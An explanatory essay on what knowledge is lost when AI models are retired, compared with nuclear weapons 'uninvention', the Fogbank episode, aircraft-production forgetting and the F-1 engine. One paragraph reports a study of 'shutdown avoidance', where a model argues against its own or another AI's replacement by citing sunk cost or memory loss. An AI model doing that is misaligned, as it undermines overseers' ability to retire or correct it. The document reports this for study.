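# Knowledge loss from decommissioning AI systems and how it shapes shutdown decisions

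## What is switched off when an AI system is retired, and what knowledge is at stake?

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training sets these numbers. A model consists of layers of simple processing nodes, and each connection between nodes has a strength, called a weight. During training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Nobody writes the resulting abilities down as rules, so they exist only in the weights. A model version is one fixed set of weights that a developer releases on a given date under a given name.

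Pre-training, the first stage of training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using feedback and narrower examples and alternating between techniques and tests until they are satisfied with the results. According to the same report, assembling the data, staff and computing power for a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

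To serve the model, a company loads the file onto chips in a data centre and runs each user's request through it, a process called inference. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft during inference, describes them as stable and long-lived, unchanged after millions of requests. So a deployed model does not wear out, and it does not learn from its users unless the developer trains it further, which produces a new version.

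Most users reach a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. An operator can therefore switch off a system and keep the model.

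### Five ways to stop

Developers routinely retire models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does so because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number it serves, according to its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). It has historically deprecated most of its models about a year after release. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be retired, and is one of several events that people loosely call shutting a model down.

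| Event | What the owner does | What stays behind | What a return takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | Announces a retirement date | Everything; the model still runs | Withdrawing the announcement |
| Temporary stop | Halts the service, meaning to resume it | Weights, software and usually the hardware | Switching the service on again |
| Rollback | Replaces a faulty version with an earlier one that is still available | Both versions | Repairing the faulty version |
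| Retirement (decommissioning) | Ends the service to users | The weights, if the owner keeps them | Computing capacity, and software that still runs the old weights |
| Deletion | Destroys every copy of the weights that it holds | Whatever remains of the data and know-how | Training again |

Companies use different terms for retirement. OpenAI calls the final state "shutdown", while Google Cloud, which offers Google's Gemini models to businesses, writes that it has "permanently deactivated" a retired model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired Claude model fail. A customer can't tell from that failure whether the developer has archived the weights or destroyed them.

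Retirement can also be partial. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they host, so a version may disappear from one platform and stay available on another. When OpenAI shuts down a model, access through its standard API ends, but some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterwards. A developer that has published a model's weights for download cannot recall them, so downloaded copies can remain in use after the developer retires the model or deletes its own copy.

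AI developers announce planned retirements in advance. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, though it may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. For example, it announced on 11 June 2026 that GPT-5 would stop accepting requests on 11 December. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI reserves the right to retire a model sooner when safety or compliance concerns require it. That exception matters here because the operator of a misbehaving system may be unable to wait six months.

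For such cases NIST, the US government's standards institute, advises organisations to prepare ways of bypassing or deactivating a system, temporarily or permanently, and to have backup systems ready to take over. It also advises them to preserve components they cannot repair and material that investigators may need. In the same guidance, NIST warns that indiscriminate deletion can increase an organisation's risk. Stopping a system and destroying it are separate decisions, and an organisation can make the first within minutes and postpone the second, even indefinitely.

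### Knowing how to ride a bicycle

Whether knowledge is lost when a system is stopped depends on the kind of knowledge. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave the example of riding a bicycle. A person can know how to ride without being able to explain how they keep their balance, and can ride well even with a mistaken theory of it. Measurement can identify some of the muscular movements involved, but a learner who has practised every movement separately still has to learn to coordinate them, which instruction cannot do for them.

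The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to technology in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Their definitions, quoted in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into "words or symbols" and so store and copy in documents or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into that form and perhaps nobody can. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, mostly through practice. If the last people who hold it die without successors, a technology can undergo what they call uninvention, so that making it again resembles inventing it again.

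Model weights don't fit this scheme neatly. Researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, so a model's abilities, like the cyclist's balance, are largely impossible to spell out. But anyone with access can copy the weights in full, so those abilities survive as long as one good copy does, unlike a cyclist's skill, which dies with the cyclist. The analogy between a retired model and a retired generation of weapons designers therefore fails for the weights. If it holds at all, it holds for the people and arrangements around them.

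### Where the knowledge sits

The knowledge tied to a deployed system is in five places: the weights; the recipe, data and staff know-how that produced them; the software and hardware that run them; the things customers have built on top; and the human skills that the system replaced. Security researchers have studied the weights and the recipe most closely, because those are what a thief would want. Their work is useful here because an asset that is easy to steal is usually easy to preserve.

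The weights are the easiest part to copy. *CloakLM* describes them as holding months of engineering and millions of dollars' worth of computing in compact, executable form, and says that anyone who obtains them can run or adapt the model at negligible extra cost. Ending a service does not delete them. They are lost only if the owner deletes every copy or the storage fails without a backup. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

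*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, points out that weights form a single digital object, while the recipe, the know-how behind them, is scattered across code, documents, messages and the minds of staff. The weights let someone use a particular model, and the know-how lets them build the next one. Some of the know-how is so compact that a researcher could give it away in a casual conversation, some fills tens of thousands of lines of code, and the rest may exist only in a few experts' heads. Training data, by contrast, are ordinary files, large but easy to copy, and an owner would lose them in the same way as weights.

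Most of the recipe survives the retirement of any single version, because the same staff normally go on to train its successor. It is at greater risk when the whole line of work ends and the team disperses, leaving behind documents that nobody else can fully interpret. Even then the loss may be temporary, since other developers often discover the same technique independently or surpass it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe. Their central recommendation against theft is to reduce the number of people who hold complete knowledge of a technique, but this probably also means that the knowledge could more easily be lost through resignations and retirements. Their study deals with keeping secrets, so it does not settle how large that risk is.

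Weights are useless without software and chips to run them. The software includes the program that loads the weights, the filters, and the scaffolding, which is the code that lets a model use tools and carry out plans. The software is easy to copy, but an operator has to buy, rent or maintain the chips. Both are mostly lost through neglect, as engineers rewrite the surrounding software for newer models and older machines leave the data centre. Even a small omission can prevent a retired system from being run again. NIST tells organisations to consider which extra items they would need to run a decommissioned system again, including details as small as usernames and passwords.

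Customers also write prompts (standing instructions for a model), build software around the model's behavior, and sometimes pay for fine-tuning, which is further training on their own examples. Prompts and code are text, so customers who have them can copy them exactly. Until recently, some customers kept their prompts on OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for that feature and told them to move the text into their own applications. Fine-tuned versions are more at risk because OpenAI shuts them down together with the base models they were built on.

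What a customer keeps may also stop working as intended, because they tuned it to one version. OpenAI and Anthropic advise customers to test a replacement on their own tasks before switching. Google Cloud offers model names that automatically point to the newest stable version, so the weights behind a name can change while a customer is using it. Dependence means that stopping a system damages other things that have come to rely on it. Much of this dependence builds up in this layer, where the developer cannot see it.

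Finally, some of the knowledge at stake lies outside the AI system, in the people who used to do its task. Once the system takes over, they get less practice, and their employer may stop training newcomers. The resulting loss of skill is usually called deskilling. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) includes it among the residues that an AI system leaves in an institution and calls it "capability debris". Frimpong argues that organisations tend to assume the old competence will return once the system has gone, but that the skilled staff may have left and those who remain may have lost confidence in their own judgement. The paper offers a classification and a mechanism without measuring how fast any of this happens.

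Human skill passes only from person to person, and a manual is a poor substitute. In Polanyi's medical example, a student can learn every symptom from a textbook and still be unable to diagnose until they have practised at the bedside. This kind of knowledge is lost when people stop using it or when the last people able to teach it leave. The loss occurs while the AI system is running, and shutting the system down only reveals it.

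### From lost knowledge to a delayed shutdown

Madhavan (2025), in *Invisible Bridges*, an essay for the US National Academy of Engineering, warns that a world built on intelligent systems could vanish suddenly and leave little trace, and urges engineers to design systems that hand their knowledge on to successors. The essay is chiefly a complaint about waste. It takes a longer argument to get from waste to danger:

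1. Retiring an AI system destroys knowledge.
2. Nobody can rebuild that knowledge at reasonable cost.
3. The people who decide on shutdowns know this, and it makes them hesitate.
4. Their hesitation keeps harmful systems running too long.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Whether retirement destroys anything depends on which of the five places is considered. A developer that archives its weights preserves the model, but a customer may still lose a fine-tuned version on the same day. For human skills, the premise that retirement causes the loss has the timing wrong. If deskilling happens during use, every extra month of operation makes it worse, so anyone worried about it has a reason to retire the system earlier.

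The claim about rebuilding concerns restart cost, which is the money and time needed to bring back a system or capability after a stop. This depends heavily on what counts as bringing it back. A hospital that wants its appointment letters written can accept any model that writes them well, while a researcher who wants to study one particular version needs exactly that version. Restart cost also differs from what the developer first spent on training. Those hundreds of millions are gone whether or not it stops the system, and it need not spend them again if it keeps the weights. People still find it hard to ignore such sums, and NIST suggests making testers independent of developers partly to counter this sunk cost fallacy.

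A serious loss of knowledge might still have no influence on the decision to retire a system. Developers retire models on a published calendar, apparently without much agonising, although a planned retirement with a successor ready is an easier decision than an emergency stop. Public guidance does bring the losses to decision-makers' attention. The Australian Government's *Statement 40*, part of its standard for AI in public agencies, calls for an analysis of dependencies and alternatives before a system is retired. But decision-makers can consider a loss without hesitating over it. Managers may also hesitate for other reasons, such as revenue or fear of blame, and mention lost knowledge because it sounds more respectable.

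The AI system might even raise the objection itself. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines a behaviour called shutdown avoidance, in which a model argues against its own replacement, or that of another AI tool, by citing transition risks, sunk cost or "institutional memory loss". A conscientious engineer might raise the same points, so a manager has to check the facts rather than judge the points by how they sound.

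Hesitating to retire a system does harm only if the system is harmful and running it longer does more harm than good. An operator with a safe fallback, meaning a tested way to move the work immediately to people or to a weaker but trusted system, can stop the system first and debate permanent retirement afterwards, so hesitation about retirement may not keep the system running any longer.

The delay in the last step, however, depends on what managers believe about the loss. Those who wrongly think that a shutdown will erase something irreplaceable will hold back just as long as those who are right, so the delay could occur even if the first two steps were false.

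## What did nuclear weapons programmes forget, and could they relearn it?

In a 1995 article, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the view, standard for decades, that nobody could forget how to make nuclear weapons. MacKenzie (1996) reprints the article with small changes in *Knowing Machines*, where he quotes a group of prominent American scholars who compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo.

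They argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented if designing them takes tacit skill as well as explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge that many people have copied will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, and after half a century of publication, much of what a bomb-maker needs to read could no longer be withdrawn. If reading were enough, the weapons could not be uninvented, as the standard view holds. But tacit skill would be lost after a long enough gap, perhaps two generations, and later designers would have only documents and old weapons to work from. There is no particular reason why their attempt should be easier than the first, and they might not even know whether they had recovered the old skill or made a new one. Archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools face the same uncertainty.

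So the case for uninvention rests on a factual claim, that making a bomb takes a lot of tacit skill.

### What the designers said

The physicists who planned the first bomb expected its design to be a small project. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. That autumn, the first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff was around 3,000. Some of the unforeseen problems were in physics, but many of the hardest were in practical engineering.

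Later designers had far more to work with than those who made that first attempt. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers there were using some of the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines, but they still did not trust the programs on their own. One designer said the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the measured result of a test came within 25 percent of it.

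Designers filled the gap with judgement, by which they meant a feel, built up over years, for which parts of a computer program to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. One designer had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook and couldn't. Newcomers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. They learned mostly by working beside senior designers, who criticised their proposals in detail during reviews. Estimates of the number of fully experienced designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to about seventy.

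Factories depended on the same kind of skill. Staff at the laboratories admitted that their documents had never been exact enough to guarantee that a plant could make the same part twice. One source explained that the laboratories had "never known enough about every detail to specify everything" that might be important. Plant workers learned to make up for what the documents lacked. For one finishing step, no instrument the engineers tried did as well as a human eye.

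Test explosions gave weapon designers a check on their judgement. A successful test did not prove a designer's theory, since several theories might fit the same result, but it left little doubt that the weapon worked. Older interviewees remembered a voluntary moratorium that began in 1958 and lasted three years, during which some senior people left and their younger colleagues came to trust the calculations. A test after the moratorium showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated one effect of ageing, which raised doubts about many weapons in the stockpile.

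All this testimony came from people with something to lose. Some of it was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, and the two sociologists accept that readers may want to discount it. But they reasonably reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

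### What happened when other countries tried

Other countries' programmes provide evidence that does not depend on what American designers wanted Congress to believe. The Soviet programme is the best test of whether documents alone are enough to reproduce a bomb. In late 1945 the head of its bomb project, Yuli Khariton, received a detailed description and diagram of an American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for Moscow. Khariton's team decided that copying it would be safest. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, and by his account they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

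Britain had people as well as documents. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, some of them helped to write a working manual from memory. But no member of the mission had seen every part of the work, and they could know what the finished weapon should look like without knowing how to make it. In 1944 British planners had imagined an atomic research establishment, including reactors, with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The weapon was intended as a copy, but it took five years, and the team changed the design twice in that time, so the result was no longer a copy.

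Even within one country, documents were of limited help to newcomers. The second American laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's files but poor relations with the staff there. Its first test failed so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. The failure is only partly evidence about tacit knowledge, since Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos.

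Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China but still needed several years to master part of it. An American official said that a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq bought a lot of relevant equipment and software abroad, but it was short of skilled people and had not built a weapon by 1991.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that every new programme they could document except Livermore's seems to have succeeded in its first test. At least three of them (the Soviet, French and Chinese) did so without much personal contact with earlier designers, which should have been impossible if tacit knowledge could pass only from person to person. Evidently a capable group can create it again. The record supports the narrower claim that recreating it is more like inventing than copying, and takes years and a large staff.

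The evidence doesn't support a figure for how long relearning takes. Every national programme also had to make its own nuclear material, which was a huge industrial job, and governments differed in how urgently they wanted a bomb, so nobody can separate the time spent relearning from the rest.

### Real but qualified

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in their abstract that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, but only "in an important (though qualified) sense", and the qualifications are substantial. Later teams would know that the task is possible, which the first team did not. Britain's success in 1952 helped persuade the French that a bomb was not only for superpowers. Some of the necessary skill also exists in civilian nuclear power and ordinary military engineering, and would survive the end of weapons work. The known programmes were all ambitious, so a group content with a crude bomb might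 need less skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt that building one would be easy but say they cannot rule it out.

They therefore do not claim that forgetting alone would keep the weapons from returning. It would slow any return and give other countries time to notice. Lasting uninvention would also need governments that no longer wanted the weapons, and control over nuclear materials. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists what a country would need to acquire the bomb, including money, specialists in several fields and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A former nuclear power would probably keep many of these long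 after its last weapons designer had retired.

The usual counterexample is the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964 Livermore hired young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb using only open sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. This is strong evidence that well-trained newcomers can design a weapon without the judgement of experienced designers, at least on paper. However, they did not build anything, and the Soviet and British teams had met many of their worst difficulties in manufacture. Laboratory staff also told the newcomers how their hypothetical tests would have turned out, which is help that real outsiders would lack.

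Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, proposes a "transactional" account of tacit knowledge, which places it in the interactions between people rather than in a stock that individuals carry and take with them when they die. If he is right, there may be no single answer to how much knowledge has been lost. The same page of instructions can be complete for the crew who wrote it but leave out things that a team hired fifteen years later needs to know.

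### Fogbank

The 1995 argument was largely about a future in which skills had faded, and part of what it described happened within about ten years. The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, and from then on it planned to refurbish its old warheads instead of designing new ones. One of the old warheads, the submarine-launched W76, contained a classified material code-named Fogbank. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had made it in the 1980s. Production ended, and the government dismantled the plant, apparently because nobody expected to need the material again.

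By 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, did need it. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant survived. NNSA knew that this was one of the biggest risks to the W76 programme and drew up a sensible plan, but mostly failed to carry it out.

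| What NNSA planned | What happened |
|---|---|
| Open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process | The plant started about a year late, after an unrealistic building schedule and a dispute over safety rules |
| Practise in the pilot plant in the meantime | Work stopped in 2003 because NNSA had moved the money to other programmes; it resumed in 2004, but NNSA did less than it had planned |
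| Develop a substitute that was easier to make | NNSA dropped the idea early and returned to it only in 2007 |

NNSA dropped the substitute partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. It had warned in its own review of an earlier refurbishment that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a bad assumption. The test ban also contributed, because it made a replacement material harder to validate. Computer models in 2000 could not show conclusively that a substitute would behave the same way, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through real nuclear tests.

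In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", but the first warhead was still a year late, arriving in September 2008. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads while it waited.

GAO put the cost at $69 million. Only $22 million went on fixing Fogbank production, and $23 million paid for work on the substitute. The remaining $24 million kept the Texas plant that assembles the warheads on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice, so some of the money went on preventing a further loss of skill. The total is a little over 2 percent of the $2.9 billion that NNSA estimated in 2008 for the W76 programme. But it covers only the overrun, so the full restart cost, including whatever NNSA had always meant to spend on the new Fogbank plant,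 must have been higher.

*Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, from the defence news site TWZ, describes a technical explanation published in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and built a modern plant to run it. The new Fogbank was purer than the old, but the warhead needed one of the missing impurities. NNSA had to change the process to return the material to its earlier, less pure standard, and it requalified production in 2008.

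This loss differs slightly from the one Polanyi's cyclist illustrates. The cyclist has a skill he can't explain, whereas the people who first made Fogbank may never have known that the impurity mattered, because their process supplied it automatically. If so, interviewing them before they retired would not necessarily have helped. A better archive might have, if it had recorded facts about the process that seemed unimportant at the time. A developer who retrains a deleted AI model from its documented recipe could have the same problem if the recipe omits a detail that nobody knew mattered.

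NNSA was luckier with another weapon, the B61 bomb. It needed a plastic that it no longer made, and it could not produce a satisfactory substitute. Then it began dismantling some older B61s and recovered the plastic from them, so it did not have to relearn how to make it. A relaxed requirement and a large cut in the number of bombs to be refurbished also helped. Similarly, AI developers who keep a retired model's weights can use the model again without relearning how to make it.

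### Forgetting or bad management?

NNSA flatly denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank in a list of questions and answers published in August 2009 and reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said that any new plant for a complex material has start-up problems, but admitted that the retirement of experienced staff "further complicated" the work. It also said four times that the new Fogbank is as good as the old, if not better.

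The denial is hard to accept literally, because NNSA had been unable to make usable Fogbank in early 2007, and the Los Alamos article from the same year as the denial was titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". But the two sides may have meant different things. NNSA could have had a recipe, in the sense of historical records to work from, and still been unable to get the right result with it. MacKenzie and Spinardi would have predicted roughly this.

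A stronger objection is that the knowledge loss was real but explains less of the delay than claimed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for arms reductions, read the GAO audit as a story of poor planning and incompetent management. GAO's evidence supports much of this. The new plant started about a year late, the first warhead was also about a year late, and the auditors thought NNSA might have avoided or at least reduced the delay by following its own plan. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the plant's construction.

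The two explanations are compatible. Lost knowledge made the work slow and unpredictable, and bad management used up the time NNSA had set aside to allow for that. With the two years of trial production it had planned, NNSA would still have had to pay to relearn the process, but it might well have found the missing impurity before the deadline. Few people outside the weapons laboratories would then have heard of Fogbank.

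### An argument for new warheads

While NNSA was struggling with Fogbank, it was asking Congress for a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear policy, reproduced an NNSA chart of the design's advantages. One was that it would eliminate an expensive "specialty" material and the unique facilities needed to produce it. The blog linked this to Fogbank.

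According to *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by the pro-disarmament group Nukewatch, people had at various times used Fogbank to make a broader version of the argument. They said refurbishment would fail in the long run because materials would change and skilled workers would leave, so the country should design and build replacements while it still could. Nukewatch thought the recovery of Fogbank refuted this, since all it took was some emphasis on restarting production.

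That goes too far. Recovering one material does not show that every other could be recovered, and this one took eight years of effort. Engineers could also reasonably want a warhead that avoids hard-to-make materials. But the argument for a new warhead had a weakness that Nukewatch did not mention. The same agency, NNSA, would have had to build it, and GAO concluded that the management failures raised serious questions about whether it could.

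Weapons designers made similar arguments before Fogbank. They warned that their judgement would wither without tests, which was a reason to keep testing, and it was their own work that would otherwise stop. This does not make them wrong, and some reached a conclusion that hardly served their interests. MacKenzie describes a 1993 discussion among current and retired Los Alamos staff in which someone suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the United States should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons. Nobody objected in the published record. Fear of losing knowledge can lead people either to continue a programme or to end it properly, depending on what they think of running it on half-remembered skills.

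Fear of losing knowledge did not prevail in the decisions that mattered here. The United States stopped testing despite the designers' warnings. Congress withdrew funding for the Reliable Replacement Warhead in 2008, and President Obama cancelled it the following year. The closure of the Fogbank plant seems to have involved too little caution. NNSA says the decision came before anyone had envisaged refurbishing the W76, so whoever closed the plant had little reason to consider what restarting production would take. People in nuclear weapons programmes did argue for carrying on because stopping would lose knowledge, but there is little sign that this argument kept anything running.

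The Fogbank episode has lasted better as a warning about planning. TWZ reports that in March 2020 a GAO director reminded Congress of it when discussing future warheads, which would need explosives that NNSA had not made at scale since 1993.

Fogbank is a mild test of uninvention. Production stopped for between fifteen and twenty years, well short of two generations, and NNSA had historical records, a pilot plant, a generous budget and a customer willing to wait. Under those conditions, it regained the capability about eight years after setting out to do so, one year behind schedule and $69 million over budget. It delivered the last of the refurbished W76 warheads in 2018.

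## How fast does know-how decay when a production line stops?

Fogbank took eight years to recover, but we can't work out a rate of decay from that case because nobody measured how much the staff knew from one year to the next. Aircraft and ship builders did record the hours of labour that went into each unit, and economists have used those records to estimate how quickly a workforce loses what it has learned.

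### The learning curve, with a leak

Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, traces the idea to T. P. Wright, who noticed in 1936 that the labour, materials and overheads needed to build an aeroplane fell as a factory built more of them. Engineers took a rule of thumb from Wright's estimates: each doubling of total output cuts the input per unit by 20 percent. They call this an 80 percent learning curve, because the second aircraft takes 80 percent of the labour of the first, the fourth takes 80 percent of the labour of the second, and so on. As a formula,

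C = A × K^(−b)

where C is the cost of a unit, A is the cost of the first one, K is experience (the number of units built so far) and b sets the steepness of the curve. For an 80 percent curve b is about 0.32.

On this curve experience never goes away. A factory that built a thousand aircraft and then closed for ten years would reopen at the cost of the thousand-and-first. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, dropped that assumption and let experience drain away month by month:

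K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the stock of experience at the start of month t, q(t−1) is the number of units finished in the previous month, and λ is the share of the old stock that survives a month. If λ is 1, no experience is lost and the model reduces to the ordinary learning curve. If production stops, q is zero and the stock shrinks by the same proportion every month.

Suppose λ is 0.96 and the factory stops for 24 months. About 37.5 percent of the stock survives (0.96^24). On an 80 percent learning curve, the first unit after the stop then costs roughly 37 percent more than the last one before it (0.375^(−0.32) ≈ 1.37).

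Recovery is also slow. At constant output, the stock of experience levels off when each month's new experience equals what is lost. With a λ of 0.96, this happens at 25 months' worth of output. If a factory at that level stopped for two years and then resumed at its old rate, its costs two years after restarting would still be about 9 percent higher than before the stoppage.

The formula describes knowledge held by a workforce. For a file of model weights, λ is 1, so in AI any such decay would have to occur among developers' staff or the people whose work a system took over.

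### Ships and airliners

Argote and colleagues tested the formula on Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. Many yards built almost the same ship at varying speeds, so the researchers could compare how well recent output and total output predicted productivity. Recent output predicted it much better. They estimated λ at about 0.75 a month, which means that a yard that stopped work would have about 3 percent of its experience left after a year.

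Peter Thompson then went back to the original records in the US National Archives. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) found that estimates of learning changed once they accounted for the yards' investment in equipment, and that part of the apparent gain in productivity came from sacrificing quality. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used better data to allow for changes in what the yards were building, and found that the rate of forgetting was far lower than earlier estimates and "may well be zero".

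The most detailed evidence comes from a civil airliner, the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984 and gave Benkard the labour hours for nearly every one. The market was so unsteady that annual output ranged from 4 aircraft to 42, which made forgetting easier to detect. Earlier studies had mostly used military contracts, which tend to run at an even pace. Forgetting is very hard to detect under those conditions because the same figures might fit 20 percent learning with no forgetting or 25 percent learning with a little.

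The L-1011 followed a textbook learning curve for its first 112 aircraft. Number 112, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Hours per aircraft then rose to a second peak with number 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

An ordinary learning curve can't turn upwards like that. Even after adjusting for the production rate, it left about a third of the variation in labour hours unexplained. When Benkard allowed experience to decay, the unexplained share fell below a tenth. He estimated λ, the share of experience retained each month, at 0.952 in the simplest version of the model and 0.960 in the preferred version, which also accounted for a new variant of the aircraft. At 0.960, 61 percent of the stock of experience remains after a year.

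| Estimate | Monthly λ | Experience left after one year | After two years | Unit cost after a two-year stop, on an 80 percent curve (before the stop = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | about 0.75 | 3% | 0.1% | 9.2 |
| Benkard, L-1011, forgetting only | 0.952 | 55% | 31% | 1.46 |
| Benkard, L-1011, allowing for a new variant | 0.960 | 61% | 38% | 1.37 |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | close to 1, possibly 1 | up to 100% | up to 100% | 1.0 if nothing drains away |

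The last column uses the same learning curve throughout to make the estimates comparable, but the L-1011's own curve was steeper. Doubling the stock of experience cut labour per aircraft by about 36 percent, and on that curve a two-year stop would raise it by about 85 percent. The extra labour needed after a stop therefore depends on how much labour the experience was saving as well as on how fast the experience is lost. Lockheed never stopped production for two years, so all of these figures are extrapolated from busy and slack periods to a complete closure, which may work differently.

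### What else can look like forgetting

A factory becomes less productive when it starts making something unfamiliar, and to an outside observer this looks the same as losing experience. When Thompson accounted for changes in the product mix at the shipyards, most of the forgetting that earlier researchers had reported disappeared from the estimates.

A design change explained the L-1011 figures almost as well as forgetting did. In 1978 Lockheed began building a variant called the -500, with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, on the same line as the older versions. Benkard tested a model that replaced forgetting with a fixed penalty from the date the -500 arrived, and it fitted about as closely overall as the forgetting models.

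Benkard rejected this explanation because the timing didn't fit. The penalty didn't account for the early part of the rise in labour hours, the later peak, or why the -500 kept getting harder to build for about two years after its introduction, when the range of products was no longer changing. When he included both explanations in the same equation, the penalty fell almost to zero.

The design change still increased the labour needed. Benkard estimated that about 70 percent of the experience from one version carried over to the other, so the first -500 took roughly 25 percent more than another of the older version would have. A model that leaves this out overestimates the rate of forgetting, which is why the simplest model gave the lower value of λ.

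Benkard ruled out several other explanations more easily. The machinists' strike at the end of 1977 came when Lockheed was building few aircraft, more than two years before labour hours per aircraft peaked. Keeping idle workers on the payroll through the slump would have made hours per aircraft peak when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high.

Staff turnover is harder to classify because it is one of the ways a firm loses know-how. Benkard points out that a company can lose experience without any individual forgetting anything, because laid-off workers find other jobs and the company has to train newcomers when orders return. Lockheed's union contract made this worse. Senior workers could claim junior workers' jobs during layoffs, and when the company expanded it had to fill vacancies from within where it could, so a single opening could move as many as ten people into work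 they had not been doing.

Preventing the loss requires practice if workers forget, but if they leave, it may be enough to keep them or arrange to get them back. Benkard suggests that firms may be able to raise λ by avoiding layoffs even when there is too little work, though the L-1011 data can't separate forgetting from turnover. Workers on that line might spend four weeks on a single assembly, so they may well have forgotten some of it between one aircraft and the next.

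The Minneapolis Fed article *Is Forgetting a Problem?* discusses two economists, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They asked whether workers on a slowing assembly line really forget or whether other disruptions raise costs. Benkard also doubts that forgetting matters in every industry. At the time, researchers had documented it in only three (aircraft, ships and service franchises), all of which are labour-intensive and have high staff turnover.

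### An engine and a submarine

The F-1 rocket engine is an example of know-how lost after a long production stop. Five F-1s powered the first stage of the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon and last flew in 1973. The engine's drawings survived, contrary to a popular story that NASA lost them, but the practical knowledge of the people who had used them did not. Lee Hutchinson, who reported on the engine for Ars Technica in 2013, explained that workers had built each F-1 largely by hand and that each had undocumented quirks.

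Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center who were too young to have worked on the Saturn V took apart a stored F-1 engine to learn from it. They scanned the parts to make digital models, and in January 2013 they fired a refurbished gas generator, the component that drives the engine's pumps. With a preserved engine, they could learn details missing from the drawings by examining the welds and adjustments, even those nobody had written down.

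NASA was looking for ideas for a new booster, not trying to restart production of the F-1, and the companies that proposed an updated F-1 meant to simplify it with modern manufacturing. NASA never ordered the engine, so nobody found out what a faithful copy would have cost.

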